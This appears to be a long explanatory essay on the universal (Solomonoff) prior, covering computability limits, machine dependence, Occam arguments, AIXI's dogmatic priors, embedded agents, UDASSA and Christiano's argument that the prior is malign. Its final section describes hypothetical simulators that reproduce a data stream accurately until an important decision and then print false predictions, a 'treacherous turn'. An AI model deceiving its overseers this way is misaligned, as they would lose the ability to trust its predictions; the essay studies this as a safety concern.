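Levin's semi-computable distributions seem to avoid this problem. To see why, suppose a computer could list all the programs that take a whole number, always finish, and return a whole number. Call them f<sub>1</sub>, f<sub>2</sub>, f<sub>3</sub> and so on, and define g(n) = f<sub>n</sub>(n) + 1. The function g also always finishes, but it differs from f<sub>1</sub> at 1, from f<sub>2</sub> at 2, and so on, so it isn't on the list. Therefore no computer can produce such a list. If we also admit programs that sometimes run forever, the contradiction disappears, because the program for g can be on the list at number k, with f<sub>k</sub>(k) never finishing.

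Levin did the same with probabilities. A computer can't list all the computable distributions, but it can list the semi-computable ones, which include distributions that lose some probability to programs that stop printing. Because this larger class can be listed, it contains a distribution that dominates all the others. The universal prior learns every computable pattern, and a computer can approximate it from below, so it appears to satisfy Putnam's two conditions if we relax the second one slightly.

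A computer can approximate M(x), the probability of a whole string, from below, but it can't approximate predictions that way. A prediction is a ratio, M(x1)/M(x), and the estimates of both parts rise as the computer finds more programs. Suppose it first finds a ten-bit program that prints x followed by a 1. The estimated probability of a 1 is then 1. Later it finds an eight-bit program that prints x followed by a 0, which has four times the weight, and the estimate drops to 1/5. After that it finds a seven-bit program that prints x followed by a 1, and the estimate rises to 9/13, or about 0.69. The estimates eventually approach the right answer, but they can move in either direction, and nobody can tell at any stage how far off they are.

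Computability theorists call such a quantity limit-computable. Leike and Hutter compare the program that estimates it to an anytime algorithm, which gives a provisional answer whenever we interrupt it. They argue that any useful ideal must be at least limit-computable, since an ordinary computer can't approach anything beyond that level, even with unlimited time.

Leike and Hutter proved that no method can approximate the universal prior's predictions from below, and Sterkenburg gives a shorter proof. Suppose that such a method exists, and that we start by writing ones. An endless sequence of ones is computable, so the universal prior's probability for another 1 must eventually exceed one half. The method's estimates can only rise, so once one of them passes one half, we know that the true probability has too. We then write a 0, return to writing ones until the probability of another 1 exceeds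 one half, write another 0, and so on. We never wait forever, because a sequence that continued with only ones after any of these zeros would also be computable. The resulting sequence is computable, but the universal prior gives the wrong bit a probability above one half infinitely often, which contradicts the theorem that it learns every computable sequence.

The proof fails for limit-computable predictions, as it should, because an estimate above one half might later fall back, so we would never know when to write the 0. Putnam's second condition was already weaker than full computability. He asked only that we be able to calculate how many more confirming cases would take the probability above one half, and approximation from below is enough for that. As Sterkenburg notes, Putnam's original argument therefore already covers predictions that can only be approximated from below.

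The main versions of the prior reach different levels:

| Quantity | How a computer can approach it |
|---|---|
| M(x), the probability of a string | From below |
| M(x1)/M(x), the prediction | Only in the limit |
| Solomonoff's rescaled prior | Only in the limit |
| The prior without programs that stop printing | Not even in the limit, on some universal machines |

The last row removes programs that stop printing, which requires knowing which programs print forever. The result is a little surprising, because this seems the most natural way to get rid of the missing probability. Leike and Hutter built a universal machine in which certain short codes start special programs. Program n prints forever if and only if n belongs to a set that no limit computation can determine. On this machine, the string of n + 1 ones followed by a 0 has the same probability as the string of n + 1 zeros followed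 by a 1, unless program n prints forever, which adds 2<sup>−n−2</sup> to the probability of the first string. A limit computation of these probabilities could therefore determine the set.

### What is left of universality

Allowing limit-computable predictors to count as methods still doesn't give us a universal one. A universal predictor would then have to do as well as every limit-computable predictor, and no limit-computable predictor does. For any limit-computable predictor, Putnam's recipe gives a limit-computable sequence that the predictor never learns. Sterkenburg shows that the same problem arises at every higher level in the standard classification of incomputable functions.

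In practice, anyone who wants a prediction has to stop the calculation at some point. If a computable rule determines when to stop, the whole procedure is a computable predictor, and Putnam's theorem applies to it. If no computable rule could determine this, being able to approximate the predictor doesn't help us.

A defender can instead give up computability and keep only the claim that the universal prior learns from every computable source. Sterkenburg replies that a simpler predictor would then be enough. We could average all the computable distributions, with any positive weights that sum to one. That mixture also learns from every computable source, and its probabilities sum to one. No computer can run it, because no computer can list the distributions, but the defender has already given up computability.

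Sterkenburg concludes that there can be no universal prediction method, which is right if a method has to be something we can carry out. The regret theorem still holds for M as a mathematical object, so it might be useful as a standard for judging methods that we can carry out, though that depends partly on which M we mean.

### One set of data, two machines

Let U be the universal machine from the earlier example, on which "all ones" has a weight of 2<sup>−5</sup> and "1,000 ones, then zeros" has a weight of 2<sup>−20</sup>. A second machine, V, runs every program just as U does but flips each output bit after the thousandth. V is also universal. To make it imitate any machine T, we give it U's code for a machine that runs T and flips the bits after the thousandth. V flips them again, which restores T's output.

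Any program that prints ones forever on U prints 1,000 ones and then zeros on V, and the other way round. The weights are therefore exchanged:

| Hypothesis | Weight on U | Weight on V |
|---|---|---|
| All ones | 2<sup>−5</sup> | 2<sup>−20</sup> |
| 1,000 ones, then zeros | 2<sup>−20</sup> | 2<sup>−5</sup> |
| Fair coin | 2<sup>−3</sup> | 2<sup>−3</sup> |

The two machines give the same probability to every string of up to 1,000 bits, since they differ only in what they print afterwards. A learner using U and one using V will therefore agree on the first thousand predictions, whatever the data. If all thousand bits are ones, and we again ignore other hypotheses, the learner using U gives odds of 32,768 to 1 that the next bit is a 1, while the learner using V gives the same odds that it is a 0.

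The mention of the thousandth bit in V's definition doesn't show that V is more contrived than U, because we could equally well start with V and define U as the machine that runs every program as V does and reverses the bits after the thousandth. This is Goodman's puzzle about "green" and "grue", applied to machines instead of vocabularies.

The invariance theorem holds for U and V, but it doesn't help either learner predict the bit at place 1,001. The code that makes U imitate V must have at least 15 bits in this example, so the theorem allows the first learner to lose 15 bits more than the second, and it would lose all 15 in a single prediction if that place held a 0. More data before the switch wouldn't solve the problem, because we can build another machine that reverses the bits after the quadrillionth place, and specifying that place takes only about 50 bits plus a small overhead. Two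 machines can therefore be close by the theorem's measure, agree on a quadrillion observations, and disagree almost completely about the next one.

As Sterkenburg explains, it matters whether we fix the machines or the data first. If we fix two machines and let the data grow, the difference between their description lengths, divided by the amount of data, shrinks to zero. But if we fix the data first, we can choose machines that make the difference as large as we like. A programmer could build the record of an experiment, and any continuation of it, into a universal machine so that the one-bit program "1" prints it all. Scientists are in the position of fixing the data first, because they always have a fixed, finite body of data.

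Rathmanner and Hutter accept that for a short sequence and any finite continuation, some universal machine predicts that continuation. They propose putting everything we already know, perhaps all of scientific knowledge, in front of the new data, so that the sequence is long and the choice of machine should matter much less. They also suggest measuring description length relative to that knowledge. Either step would help against a machine chosen without regard to the evidence, because a large and varied record would soon reveal most strange biases. Neither step helps against a machine like V whose switch comes after the end of the record. To exclude such machines, we need some reason to call them unnatural, and Rathmanner and Hutter acknowledge that there is no agreed formal definition of a natural machine.

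### Whether simplicity does any work

The two machines also pose a problem for a common argument for Occam's razor. In Sterkenburg's account, its premises are that the universal predictor gives greater probability to simpler continuations of the data, and that Solomonoff proved this predictor is reliable. The supposed conclusion is that a preference for simplicity generally leads us to the truth.

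Sterkenburg's main objection relies on a representation theorem that extends his results about biased coins and weighted mixtures. The random bits can come from any computable source that gives no single infinite sequence a positive probability. As long as the machines are suited to that source, they produce exactly the same class of priors as they would with fair coins. Averaging all the semi-computable distributions with any computable set of positive weights also gives this class.

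The proof in *A generalized characterization of algorithmic probability* constructs the required machine in stages. Suppose we want the machine to produce a semi-computable distribution from the bits of some source. Whenever our estimate of a string's probability rises, we pick unused inputs whose total probability under the source closely matches the increase, and make the machine print the string on those inputs. We can always get close enough because the source gives no infinite sequence a positive probability, so long enough inputs are as improbable as we want. The paper proves a similar result for machines that print one finite string and then halt.

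Only the construction with fair coins makes a program's weight depend on its length alone, so we can also describe any of these priors without mentioning length. Sterkenburg argues that the predictor's reliability must come from a property it has under every description, and the proof of reliability uses only dominance.

We can check this by disrupting the preference for simplicity, randomly shuffling the weights of the first million hypotheses on the list so that some very short ones become less probable than some much longer ones. Every hypothesis still has a positive weight, so the new mixture still learns from every computable source. The bound on the number of errors becomes looser for some sources and tighter for others. Sources with high weight are easier to learn in every Bayesian mixture, whatever determines the weights.

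Weights based on program length also dominate other semi-computable weights. No other such set can exceed them by more than a fixed factor on any hypothesis, so they can't do much worse than any other set, for any source. This is a good reason to use them, but it applies just as well to weights based on V. It gives no reason to think that hypotheses which are short on U are more likely to be true than hypotheses which are short on V.

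### The prior as a gold standard

Solomonoff said in 1997 that his prior could serve as a "gold standard" for inductive systems even though nobody can compute it. Rathmanner and Hutter defend this view by comparing the prior to other ideals that we can't reach. A computer that searched every line of play to the end would play perfect chess, but there are too many lines to search. Deep Blue searched far fewer and still beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. Quantum electrodynamics in principle predicts chemical reactions, though chemists mostly have to approximate it. Any position of a Rubik's cube can be solved in 20 moves or fewer, which gives human solvers a target even if they can't find the shortest solution.

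One approximation to the universal prior is context tree weighting, which was first developed for data compression. It averages over all rules that predict the next bit from recent bits, up to a fixed number of them. The number of rules grows extremely fast as this limit increases, but the algorithm calculates the average exactly and efficiently. It compresses many kinds of data very well, but it shares the limitation that Putnam found in Carnap's laws. If the ones in a sequence fall at prime-numbered places, the gaps between them tend to grow, and a method that uses only a fixed number of recent bits will keep giving most of those ones a low probability.

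Rathmanner and Hutter argue that an incomputable ideal differs little in practice from one that would take longer than the age of the universe to compute. They are right for an engineer who needs an answer soon. But the comparison with chess is weaker when we want to judge how good an approximation is. The rules of chess determine which moves are best, and in a simple endgame a finite calculation can check a program's play against perfect play. The universal prior has infinitely many versions, and in general we cannot calculate how far an approximation is from any of them.

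Sterkenburg goes further and argues that every computable predictor counts as an approximation to the universal prior. Given any such predictor, we can design a universal machine whose shortest codes all lead to it, then choose limits on program length and running time that exclude everything else. Even Laplace's rule can be obtained this way, and raising the limits would recover a full universal prior. The advice to approximate the universal prior therefore rules out no computable predictor unless we have a further reason to prefer one machine or one set of limits.

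### Neth's dilemma

Defenders of the universal prior have a standard reply to each problem. They argue that the prior's dependence on the machine matters little because different universal priors eventually agree. Each one dominates all the others, so their predictions converge with probability one if the data come from a computable source. But for any two universal priors, there are particular sequences on which they never come to agree. Defenders answer the objection that nobody can compute the prior by saying that we can use computable approximations.

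The philosopher Sven Neth argued in 2023 that a defender can't give both answers, and Sterkenburg endorses the observation behind the argument. The proof of convergence requires each prior to dominate the other, but computable approximations don't in general dominate each other. Putnam's theorem implies that each approximation gives probability zero to at least one infinite computable sequence, which another approximation may learn quickly.

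Laplace's rule and the repaired version of it show how badly two computable predictors can disagree. Suppose the data are 1010101010 and continue in the same way. Laplace's rule gives those ten bits a probability of 1/2,772, while the alternating hypothesis gives them a probability of one. The repaired predictor started with equal weights on the two, so it now gives endless alternation a probability above 99.9 per cent, and this will rise as the pattern continues. Laplace's rule still gives the next 1 a probability of one half, and it gives endless alternation a probability of zero however long the pattern continues.

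If we required all acceptable approximations to agree about which sequences are possible, they would converge. But they would all have to rule out some computable sequences in advance, including the ones that Putnam's recipe builds against them. This assumes more about the world than that it is computable, and the universal prior was supposed to make such assumptions unnecessary.

One reply comes from ideal epistemology, the search for standards of rationality that no limited reasoner could meet but that real reasoners can try to approach. Jennifer Carr has defended this project, and Sterkenburg compares the gold-standard defence to it. On this view, an approximation is only a tool for estimating what the ideal recommends. If two approximations give different answers, at least one is inaccurate, but that is no objection to the ideal. Similarly, two chess programs can disagree about a move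 without casting doubt on whether a best move exists.

This reply partly succeeds, because if we fix the machine and the data and let the program run longer and longer, its estimate approaches the prediction of that machine's universal prior. But if we fix the limits on the calculation and let the data grow, we have a computable predictor that will never learn some patterns. Increasing the limits as the data arrive doesn't avoid this if a computable schedule determines the increases, since the result is still a computable predictor. It is also hard to say what it would mean for a physical reasoner to hold the incomputable prior and merely estimate it, if everything the reasoner does follows from a computable procedure. The reply also leaves open which machine's prior is the ideal one.

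Sterkenburg thinks the remaining advice amounts to including as many hypotheses as possible, which we hardly needed the theory to know. He would rather have researchers examine the inductive bias of the methods they actually use. The theory does provide somewhat more than that advice, since it gives an exact bound, in bits, on how much a mixture can lose relative to each hypothesis it includes. But this bound holds for any Bayesian mixture, and the user must still choose the hypotheses and weights.

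### Fewer changes of mind

Formal learning theory offers a different defence of Occam's razor, one that doesn't need a prior. The theory studies when a method of inquiry is certain to reach the truth eventually. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Learning Theory* names Putnam, Glymour and Kelly among the philosophers who have worked on it. Kelly argues that a learner who prefers simpler hypotheses will reach the truth with fewer changes of mind in the worst case, without claiming that those hypotheses are more probable.

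Suppose we know that the data are either all ones, or some number of ones followed by zeros forever. A learner who assumes "all ones" until a 0 arrives will change their mind at most once. Another learner starts with "1,000 ones, then zeros". If the ones continue past the thousandth place, this learner must drop that hypothesis and eventually adopt "all ones", or they would never reach the truth if the ones went on forever. A 0 could then arrive, say at place 5,000, and force a second change. Any learner who begins by predicting a switch can face two changes.

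This result doesn't depend on which machine or vocabulary we use. If we flip every bit after the thousandth, both in the data and in all the hypotheses, "all ones" becomes "1,000 ones, then zeros", and the best strategy is to start with that hypothesis. In both cases, the favoured hypothesis is the one from which the alternatives branch off at later and later places.

But we still have to choose which alternatives to consider. If we had started with the reversed list, without reversing the data, we would have expected zeros after the thousandth place by the same reasoning. The argument also gives little guidance for the enormous range of hypotheses in the universal prior. Every computable sequence has others that branch off from it arbitrarily late, so any learner may have to change their mind any number of times, and counting mind changes in the worst case no longer favours one starting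 point over another.

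## From predicting a sequence to being an observer in a world

The universal prior can in principle predict the bits from a robot's camera like any other sequence. In *A Complete Theory of Everything (will be subjective)*, Hutter (2009) assumes that an observer's whole experience is one growing string of bits, and that physical objects are part of the observer's explanation of that string. This assumption suits a robot, which can store its camera's signal in a file. For people, Hutter suggests using the signals in the optic and other sensory nerves. Wei Dai is less sure, and asks in *Open Problems Related to Solomonoff Induction* how we could apply the theory to ourselves if our perceptions don't consist of symbols.

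The robot differs from the earlier examples in two ways. It can move, so its choices affect which bits arrive next. Its bits also come from one place in a large world, so a program that simulates the world correctly can't predict them unless it also specifies that place.

### An agent that chooses its own data

The best-known theory of a universal agent is AIXI, which Hutter introduced in 2000. At each step, the agent chooses an action and then receives a percept, which consists of an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. A hypothesis about the environment is a program that reads the actions one at a time and prints a percept after each, so it also covers courses of action that the agent never takes. If the agent takes the actions a, the universal prior over environments gives the percepts e the probability

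ξ(e | a) = the sum of 2<sup>−length(p)</sup> over all minimal programs p that print e when they read a.

AIXI takes the action with the highest expected reward. The calculation averages over everything that might happen next, weighted by ξ, on the assumption that AIXI will also choose the best action at every later step. Distant rewards usually count for less than immediate ones.

According to *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), researchers conjectured that AIXI would almost surely learn to act optimally in any computable environment. Laurent Orseau showed that it doesn't. Hutter had proved only that AIXI's estimate of the reward from its own behaviour converges to the correct value. AIXI need not learn what would have happened if it had acted differently.

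Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed how much harm this can do. Suppose an agent has two levers. The left one pays 0.05 every time, and the right one would pay 1. Let ν be an environment that behaves just as ξ predicts while the agent keeps pulling the left lever, but pays nothing ever again once the agent pulls the right one. They combine the two into a new prior,

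ξ′ = ½ν + (ε/2)ξ,

where ε is a small number. This is still a universal prior, because every environment in ξ keeps some positive weight. If ε is 0.01, the weights are 0.5 and 0.005, so the agent is 99 per cent sure that pulling the right lever would be a disaster. That action is worth nothing under ν and at most 1 under ξ, so its expected reward is below 0.01. As long as the agent expects more than that from the left lever, it pulls the left lever and receives 0.05. But ν and ξ gave this result the same probability, so Bayes' rule leaves the agent 99 per cent sure of ν, and it makes the same choice at every later step.

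A predictor can't get stuck like this. The learner who wrongly expected a 0 after 1,000 ones would see the next bit anyway and correct the mistake. ξ′ predicts percepts nearly as well as ξ, with a regret of less than eight bits on any data, but the agent that uses it forgoes 95 per cent of the available reward forever.

Leike and Hutter call ξ′ a dogmatic prior and prove that one exists for every computable policy. Under this prior, AIXI follows the policy as long as it expects more than ε reward from doing so. For example, in a game that gives a reward of 1 for each correctly predicted bit, a dogmatic prior can keep AIXI on a strategy that gets only every third bit right, which is worse than tossing a coin. Leike and Hutter also give a universal machine that makes every action look equally good to an agent with a fixed lifetime of m steps and two possible actions. The machine reads m extra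 bits at the start of each program that determine which of the agent's actions it reverses. Since those bits are equally likely to be 0 or 1 under the prior, the agent expects the same results whatever it does.

Leike and Hutter consider these machines unnatural. Markus Müller tried to single out the natural ones by letting universal machines simulate each other at random, with shorter interpreters more likely, and looking for the long-run share of time spent on each machine. He found that no stable shares exist. There is therefore no invariance theorem for AIXI. Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), calls AIXI a "relative" theory of intelligence because its behaviour depends on the choice of prior.

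The agent could instead explore on purpose. Tor Lattimore designed a variant that does this, and its average performance approaches the best possible on every universal machine. But it has to try actions that it predicts are very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous. An agent can also meet this standard by falling into a trap, where the best remaining action is easy to find but yields very little reward. Exploration is safer in environments where the agent can undo any mistake, but the universal prior also includes environments where it can't.

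### Laws, starting conditions and location

The second difference, that the data come from one place, affects passive predictors too. Hutter illustrates it with a program that writes out all the whole numbers in binary, one after another (1, 10, 11, 100 and so on). This very short program outputs every finite string that starts with a 1, including a complete recording of our universe, if the universe is finite. But we can't use it to predict anything until we know where in the output we are. The recording is certain to have appeared by the time the program writes the number with the same digits, but locating the recording by that number takes as many bits as writing it out.

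Hutter therefore judges a theory by the total length of its laws, its starting conditions and its specification of the observer's place. The universal prior includes the length of that specification automatically, because a program must print the sensor's data, not just simulate the world that contains the sensor. The intended hypothesis is the true account of a data stream, with the real laws, starting conditions and place of the sensor.

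Here is an illustrative budget for a camera that somebody on Earth is wearing:

| Part of the intended hypothesis | Bits | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Laws of physics | 16,000 | A tenth of the program that Hutter estimates at ten pages, as he thinks a much shorter one exists |
| Starting conditions | 1,000 | Assumed, for a simple early universe |
| Which star | 75 | Hutter's rough count of all the stars that have ever existed, 3 × 10<sup>22</sup> |
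| Which planet | 3 | Eight planets |
| Which person | 33 | Seven billion people |
| How to read the camera's signal | 1,000 | Assumed |

If the laws are probabilistic, describing the data takes additional bits to specify the outcomes of the chance events recorded in it. These bits could outnumber all those counted in the table, but a rival hypothesis that assigns the same probabilities to those outcomes needs just as many.

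Picking out the star, planet and person takes only 111 bits, so a hypothesis can describe an enormous world without becoming much longer. Hutter uses this to explain why astronomers were right to move the Earth out of the centre. Specifying which planet we are on takes three bits, and converting the planets' positions into what we see from Earth takes some more, but the simpler orbits save more than that. However, 111 extra bits lower a hypothesis's prior probability by a factor of about 2.6 × 10<sup>33</sup>. That could be decisive when the hypothesis competes with a rival that produces the same data from laws of similar length, and Paul Christiano's argument about simulators relies on this.

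The number of bits needed also depends on how we point to the camera. Giving its position in the observable universe to the nearest millimetre, and the time to the nearest millisecond, would take about 370 bits instead of 111. Both methods contribute to the universal prior, but the shorter one gets almost all the weight.

### Which observer to expect to be

If some places have shorter descriptions than others, perhaps we should expect to find ourselves in those places. This is the central idea of UDASSA, which stands for "universal distribution plus absolute self-selection assumption". The universal distribution is another name for the universal prior. Dai proposed the view on an internet mailing list in the late 1990s. According to *UDASSA*, a page on Issa Rice's wiki, Christiano seems to have reinvented it in 2011.

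Hal Finney, another member of the list, explained it in *Summary of UDASSA*. He divides a person's experience into observer-moments, each too short to contain a noticeable change. We can imagine scanning a brain at one of these moments and writing the result as a string of bits. The observer-moment's weight is the universal prior's probability for that string, and we should expect to have experiences in proportion to their weights. Finney suspected that most of the weight of people like us comes from programs with two parts, one that creates a universe and another that selects an observer from it. He argued that the two parts together can be much shorter than a program that spells out a brain state directly.

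The number 3 has a much higher weight than any brain, which seems to imply that we should expect to be the number 3. Finney answers that we should compare ourselves only with objects of a similar nature and complexity. This restriction is reasonable, but it isn't part of the universal prior.

The main attraction of UDASSA is that it can handle infinite worlds. Suppose there are infinitely many identical people in rooms numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. They can't all have the same probability, because the total would not be one. UDASSA avoids this by giving less probability to people who take a longer code to locate. If the shortest way to point to someone is by room number, in the code that writes each binary digit twice and then adds 01, the person in room 1 has a probability of 1/2, those in rooms 2 and 3 have 1/8 each, those in rooms 4 to 7 have 1/32 each, and so on, for a total of one.

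But the same rule gives strange results when the number of people is finite. If there are only ten rooms, each person should be 56 per cent sure of being in room 1, only because that room's number is short. If we offer all ten an even bet of $100 that they are in room 1, they should all accept, and nine will lose. Rice's page shows that more physical ways of locating people lead to similar trouble, which weakens the defence that real locations wouldn't be specified by door numbers. If we measure positions from some natural reference point, people near it may need fewer bits to locate, and each bit saved doubles their weight. Someone beside a black hole or under a giant arrow would be easier to find, and our weights would change as we walked around. Infinite worlds do force us to favour some observers, but that doesn't explain why we should do so when there are only ten.

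It is also hard to work out what UDASSA implies in a particular case, because nobody knows the shortest program that picks out a given observer. That program might not have separate parts for the world and the observer's location. For example, it could reuse the bits that encode the world's laws as coordinates, which would give an observer at those coordinates an unusually short description.

Dai later gave up UDASSA. In *"UDT2" and "against UD+ASSA"*, he imagines that a scientist has uploaded his mind to a computer and will support his family if he correctly guesses whether a ten-sided die shows 0. If it does, the scientist makes 90 more copies of him before he answers. Copies add weight in Finney's account, so Dai takes UDASSA to give a 0.91 probability that the die shows 0, since 91 copies with a chance of 1/10 outweigh one copy with a chance of 9/10. But all the copies give the same answer,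 and "no" helps his family in nine cases out of ten. Dai concludes that he should consider the consequences of his answer and ignore how many copies give it.

One reader replied that UDASSA might not imply a probability of 0.91. Picking out one of 91 copies takes about 6.5 extra bits, which would cancel the effect of the extra copies and leave the probability at 0.1. Two better-known rules, self-indication and self-sampling, also disagree about whether extra copies make a world more probable. The universal prior doesn't settle the question until we know the shortest programs.

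Dai proposes treating such weights as measures of how much we care about different outcomes. This makes his choice about the die straightforward, but it wouldn't justify the weights in the room example, because we would have to care 64 times as much about the person in room 1 as about the person in room 10.

### The reasoner outside its own hypotheses

Specifying where the data come from doesn't make the reasoner part of the world. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, compare AIXI to someone playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but doesn't believe the game is simulating them. They call AIXI a Cartesian dualist, after René Descartes, who held that mind and matter are separate. An observer-centred prior, called "cartesian" in the literature, is a prior over the agent's own observations that treats the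 agent as separate from the world.

Suppose a robot runs AIXI, and somebody is about to drill a hole in its processor. A hypothesis can include the drill, the processor and the loss of the camera's signal. Leike and Hutter suggest reading the missing probability in a semi-measure as the chance that the agent dies. But each hypothesis takes the agent's actions as input from outside, and nothing in it requires the simulated processor to produce them. AIXI therefore plans on the assumption that it will go on choosing the best actions, even if the damage would change how the robot chooses.

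A passive predictor has a similar blind spot. One of its hypotheses might describe a world containing a computer that runs an approximation of the same predictor. If the predictor is a real machine, this could be the intended hypothesis. The universal prior still treats it only as one way to produce the sensor data, and gives it no extra weight for containing a computer that does what the reasoner is doing.

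An exact version of AIXI can't be among its own hypotheses, because they are all semi-computable and AIXI's actions are harder to compute than any of them. Two AIXI agents in the same room would therefore each face an agent that is not among its hypotheses. They might still predict each other well for a while, but Solomonoff's convergence theorem doesn't apply, because it requires the true source of the data to be among the hypotheses.

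The same limit applies to other incomputable objects. Finney (2005), in *Problems with the Universal Distribution*, notes that the universal prior gives probability zero to a device that can tell whether any program will eventually stop. Dai thinks we should give some small probability to an alien's claim to own a device that no formal description can capture. If we met a device like Finney's, any finite list of its answers would fit some computable hypothesis, but the universal prior could never give any weight to the device always being right.

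Wyeth and Hutter tested the most direct way to put the agent back into the world, which is to let the universal prior predict actions and percepts as a single sequence. In their simplest environment, each percept repeats the agent's last action. Yet for some action sequences, the probability of the correct percept keeps falling to less than some fixed level below one, however long the pattern has held. If we rescale the probabilities as Solomonoff did, the predictor learns this environment and every other deterministic environment on its list. The failure requires incomputable actions chosen to cause it, and Wyeth and Hutter don't know whether the agent would ever choose them itself.

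They are more hopeful about reflective AIXI, which adds hypotheses that can consult a reflective oracle. This oracle answers questions about programs, including programs that use the oracle themselves. The agent is then at the same level of incomputability as the worlds it considers, so those worlds can contain the agent. A computer can approximate some reflective oracles in the limit, but the agent still has unlimited computing power, and it is unclear how it would reason about improving itself.

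Physicalist priors depart further from AIXI, and some researchers start with the world instead of the agent. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (2025) models the environment as a universal computation that simulates the agent as one of its parts. The environment also serves as the universal machine for measuring description length, which removes the arbitrary choice of machine for anyone describing the agent from outside. The agent can't use that measure to choose its own prior, because it would first have to know which world it was in.

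## Christiano's 2016 argument that simulators would control the predictions

The universal prior gives the most weight to the shortest programs that reproduce the data, whatever else those programs compute. To reproduce the data from a camera on Earth, the intended program has to specify the laws of physics, the starting conditions and the camera's location. In a November 2016 blog post, the computer scientist Paul Christiano argued that a shorter program could print the same data. It would simulate a different, simpler universe whose inhabitants had worked out what the camera would record and arranged for the program to print it. He believed that such programs probably make up the largest part of the universal prior whenever someone uses it for a meaningful decision.

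We can call these inhabitants simulators because they reproduce someone's data stream to influence that person's predictions. A prior is malign if hypotheses containing agents with their own aims largely determine its predictions in the cases that matter.

Christiano's example is a camera that people build for an AI system in 2020, planning to base economically significant decisions on predictions of its signal. *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* describes a case where the danger is easier to see. People give a predictor some bits and ask for the next ones, which a person in a sealed room will choose after thinking for a year. The people asking want to know that person's conclusion in advance, so anyone who controlled the prediction could influence what they did in the meantime.

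### A detour that shortens the program

Mark Xu's *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (2020) uses an invented programming language, python^10, to explain how simulating a second universe could make a program shorter. It works like Python, except that every letter outside quotation marks must be typed ten times, so a 1,000-letter program would need 10,000 letters. But the command exec runs text in quotation marks as an ordinary Python program. Typing exec takes 40 letters in python^10, so the same program needs only about 1,040. Nearly every long program is shortest when written this way. If python^10 had safety features that Python lacks, most of the shortest programs would bypass them.

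Xu then considers four programs that predict what a certain person will type next by simulating the person's immediate surroundings, the whole Earth, our universe from its beginning, or another universe whose inhabitants simulate ours. The program for our universe may well be shorter than the one for the Earth, because the early universe was simpler than the Earth is now, although it needs more bits to pick out the person. The program for the other universe could be shorter still, if that universe has simpler laws and its inhabitants have their own reasons for picking out this person.

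### Universes with agents in them

Christiano starts with a huge universe that has simple laws and runs for a very long time. He thinks living things with goals would probably evolve somewhere in it and spread until they controlled most of it. A program for this universe needs to specify only the laws and the starting conditions, not the life that evolves, and the universal prior doesn't penalise it for taking a long time to run. Christiano expects that even Turing machines with two to four internal states could produce universes rich enough for life, though he gives no example.

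Xu estimates the bits for one candidate, John Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that are either alive or dead. At each step, a live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes to life if exactly three are. Programmers who compete to write the shortest programs have written these rules in 6, 32, 39 or 96 bytes, depending on the language. Xu takes the shortest version and counts it as about four bytes of information. He adds eight bytes for a starting pattern in a square of 64 cells, and two for a rule that reads one cell at regular intervals. He rounds the total up to about 16 bytes, or 128 bits, and gives a range of 10 to 1,000 bytes.

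The starting pattern is the weakest part of this estimate. Xu cites a pattern of ten live cells that can grow forever and a pattern of twelve cells that copies itself in a related game. Neither shows that intelligent life could evolve from such a small pattern. The estimate also relies on the most favourable of the four languages, on the grounds that simulators would concentrate on people whose version of the universal prior favours the simulators' universe.

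### Why anyone would try

Even if many simple universes contain intelligent life, most of its members may have no interest in influencing other universes. Christiano's argument does not require many of them to try. He argues that if a civilisation has a plausible motive for doing something, there is a non-negligible chance that it will. If inhabitants adopt a strategy in one in a thousand of the possible histories of their universe, the hypothesis that they do so takes only about ten more bits to specify than the hypothesis that the universe exists.

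Simulators would want to control the universal prior's predictions so that they could influence the decisions of any people in another universe who use it. Xu gives the example of people deciding what program to write and run next. Simulators could steer them towards a program that served the simulators' interests, or even one that created the simulators in that universe.

In a later discussion, Christiano described a civilisation that lasts an extremely long time and discovers that its laws of physics are remarkably short when written for a Turing machine. Its members suspect that they exist only in the calculations of someone using the universal prior. They care mostly about their own world but are willing to devote a tiny part of their resources to this possibility.

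The simulators can use even fewer resources by choosing at random whether to try. Suppose that simulators who always try have 1,000 times as much weight as the intended hypothesis, and so 99.9 per cent of the posterior. If they tried with a probability of one half, they would have 500 times as much weight and 99.8 per cent of the posterior. A probability of 1 per cent reduces their weight by about seven bits, which would leave them with ten times as much weight as the intended hypothesis and 91 per cent of the posterior. A civilisation could therefore use no resources on the project in 99 of its 100 possible histories and keep most of its influence.

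### Reading bits out of a universe

A program that simulates a universe also needs a rule for turning that universe's history into printed bits. The simulators can't see which rule the program uses, but Christiano argues that they could still work out which rules are shortest once they understood their own physics and starting conditions. For example, in a universe like the Game of Life that began with a single live cell, one of the shortest rules would print the state of that cell at regular intervals. The simulators could then send a message by controlling that cell.

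Xu gives the example of a program in the universal prior that simulates our universe and, starting in the year 2100, prints a 1 every hour if there is a cubic metre of iron on the Moon and a 0 if there isn't. We could control what it prints by moving the iron. But the rule has to describe the year, the Moon and the iron, so the program has very little weight and controlling it would achieve little. Each additional bit in a rule halves the program's weight, so simulators could get most of the available influence by controlling a few places with very short rules. They could also send the same message through several places at once.

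Many short rules start printing long before any life exists, and the simulators have no control over those. But specifying a very late starting time adds little to a rule's length if the time is a number with a short description, such as 10<sup>100</sup>. A rule could also start printing after a pattern that would never occur naturally, which the simulators could produce when they were ready. The intended hypothesis has to specify a starting time too, since the camera's record begins long after the universe does.

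Christiano thinks the simulators have a large advantage because they can design their signal to be easy to read. The person who built the camera wasn't trying to do that. The camera's data may end up as magnetised spots on a disk, on a planet moving through space. A program that starts from fundamental physics needs many instructions to recover that data. The simulators could instead write the same data into the successive states of a single cell. Critics have questioned whether the simulators could know enough about the rule to do this.

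### Accurate predictions until the decision

Simulators have to match the camera's record exactly until the important decision, because an earlier wrong bit would rule out their program. Only then can they print something false. In the sealed room case, they would reproduce all the bits that people had given the predictor, then continue with a false version of the person's conclusion. Christiano calls this a treacherous turn. He supposes that some simulators would predict accurately forever, but that most would have an agenda.

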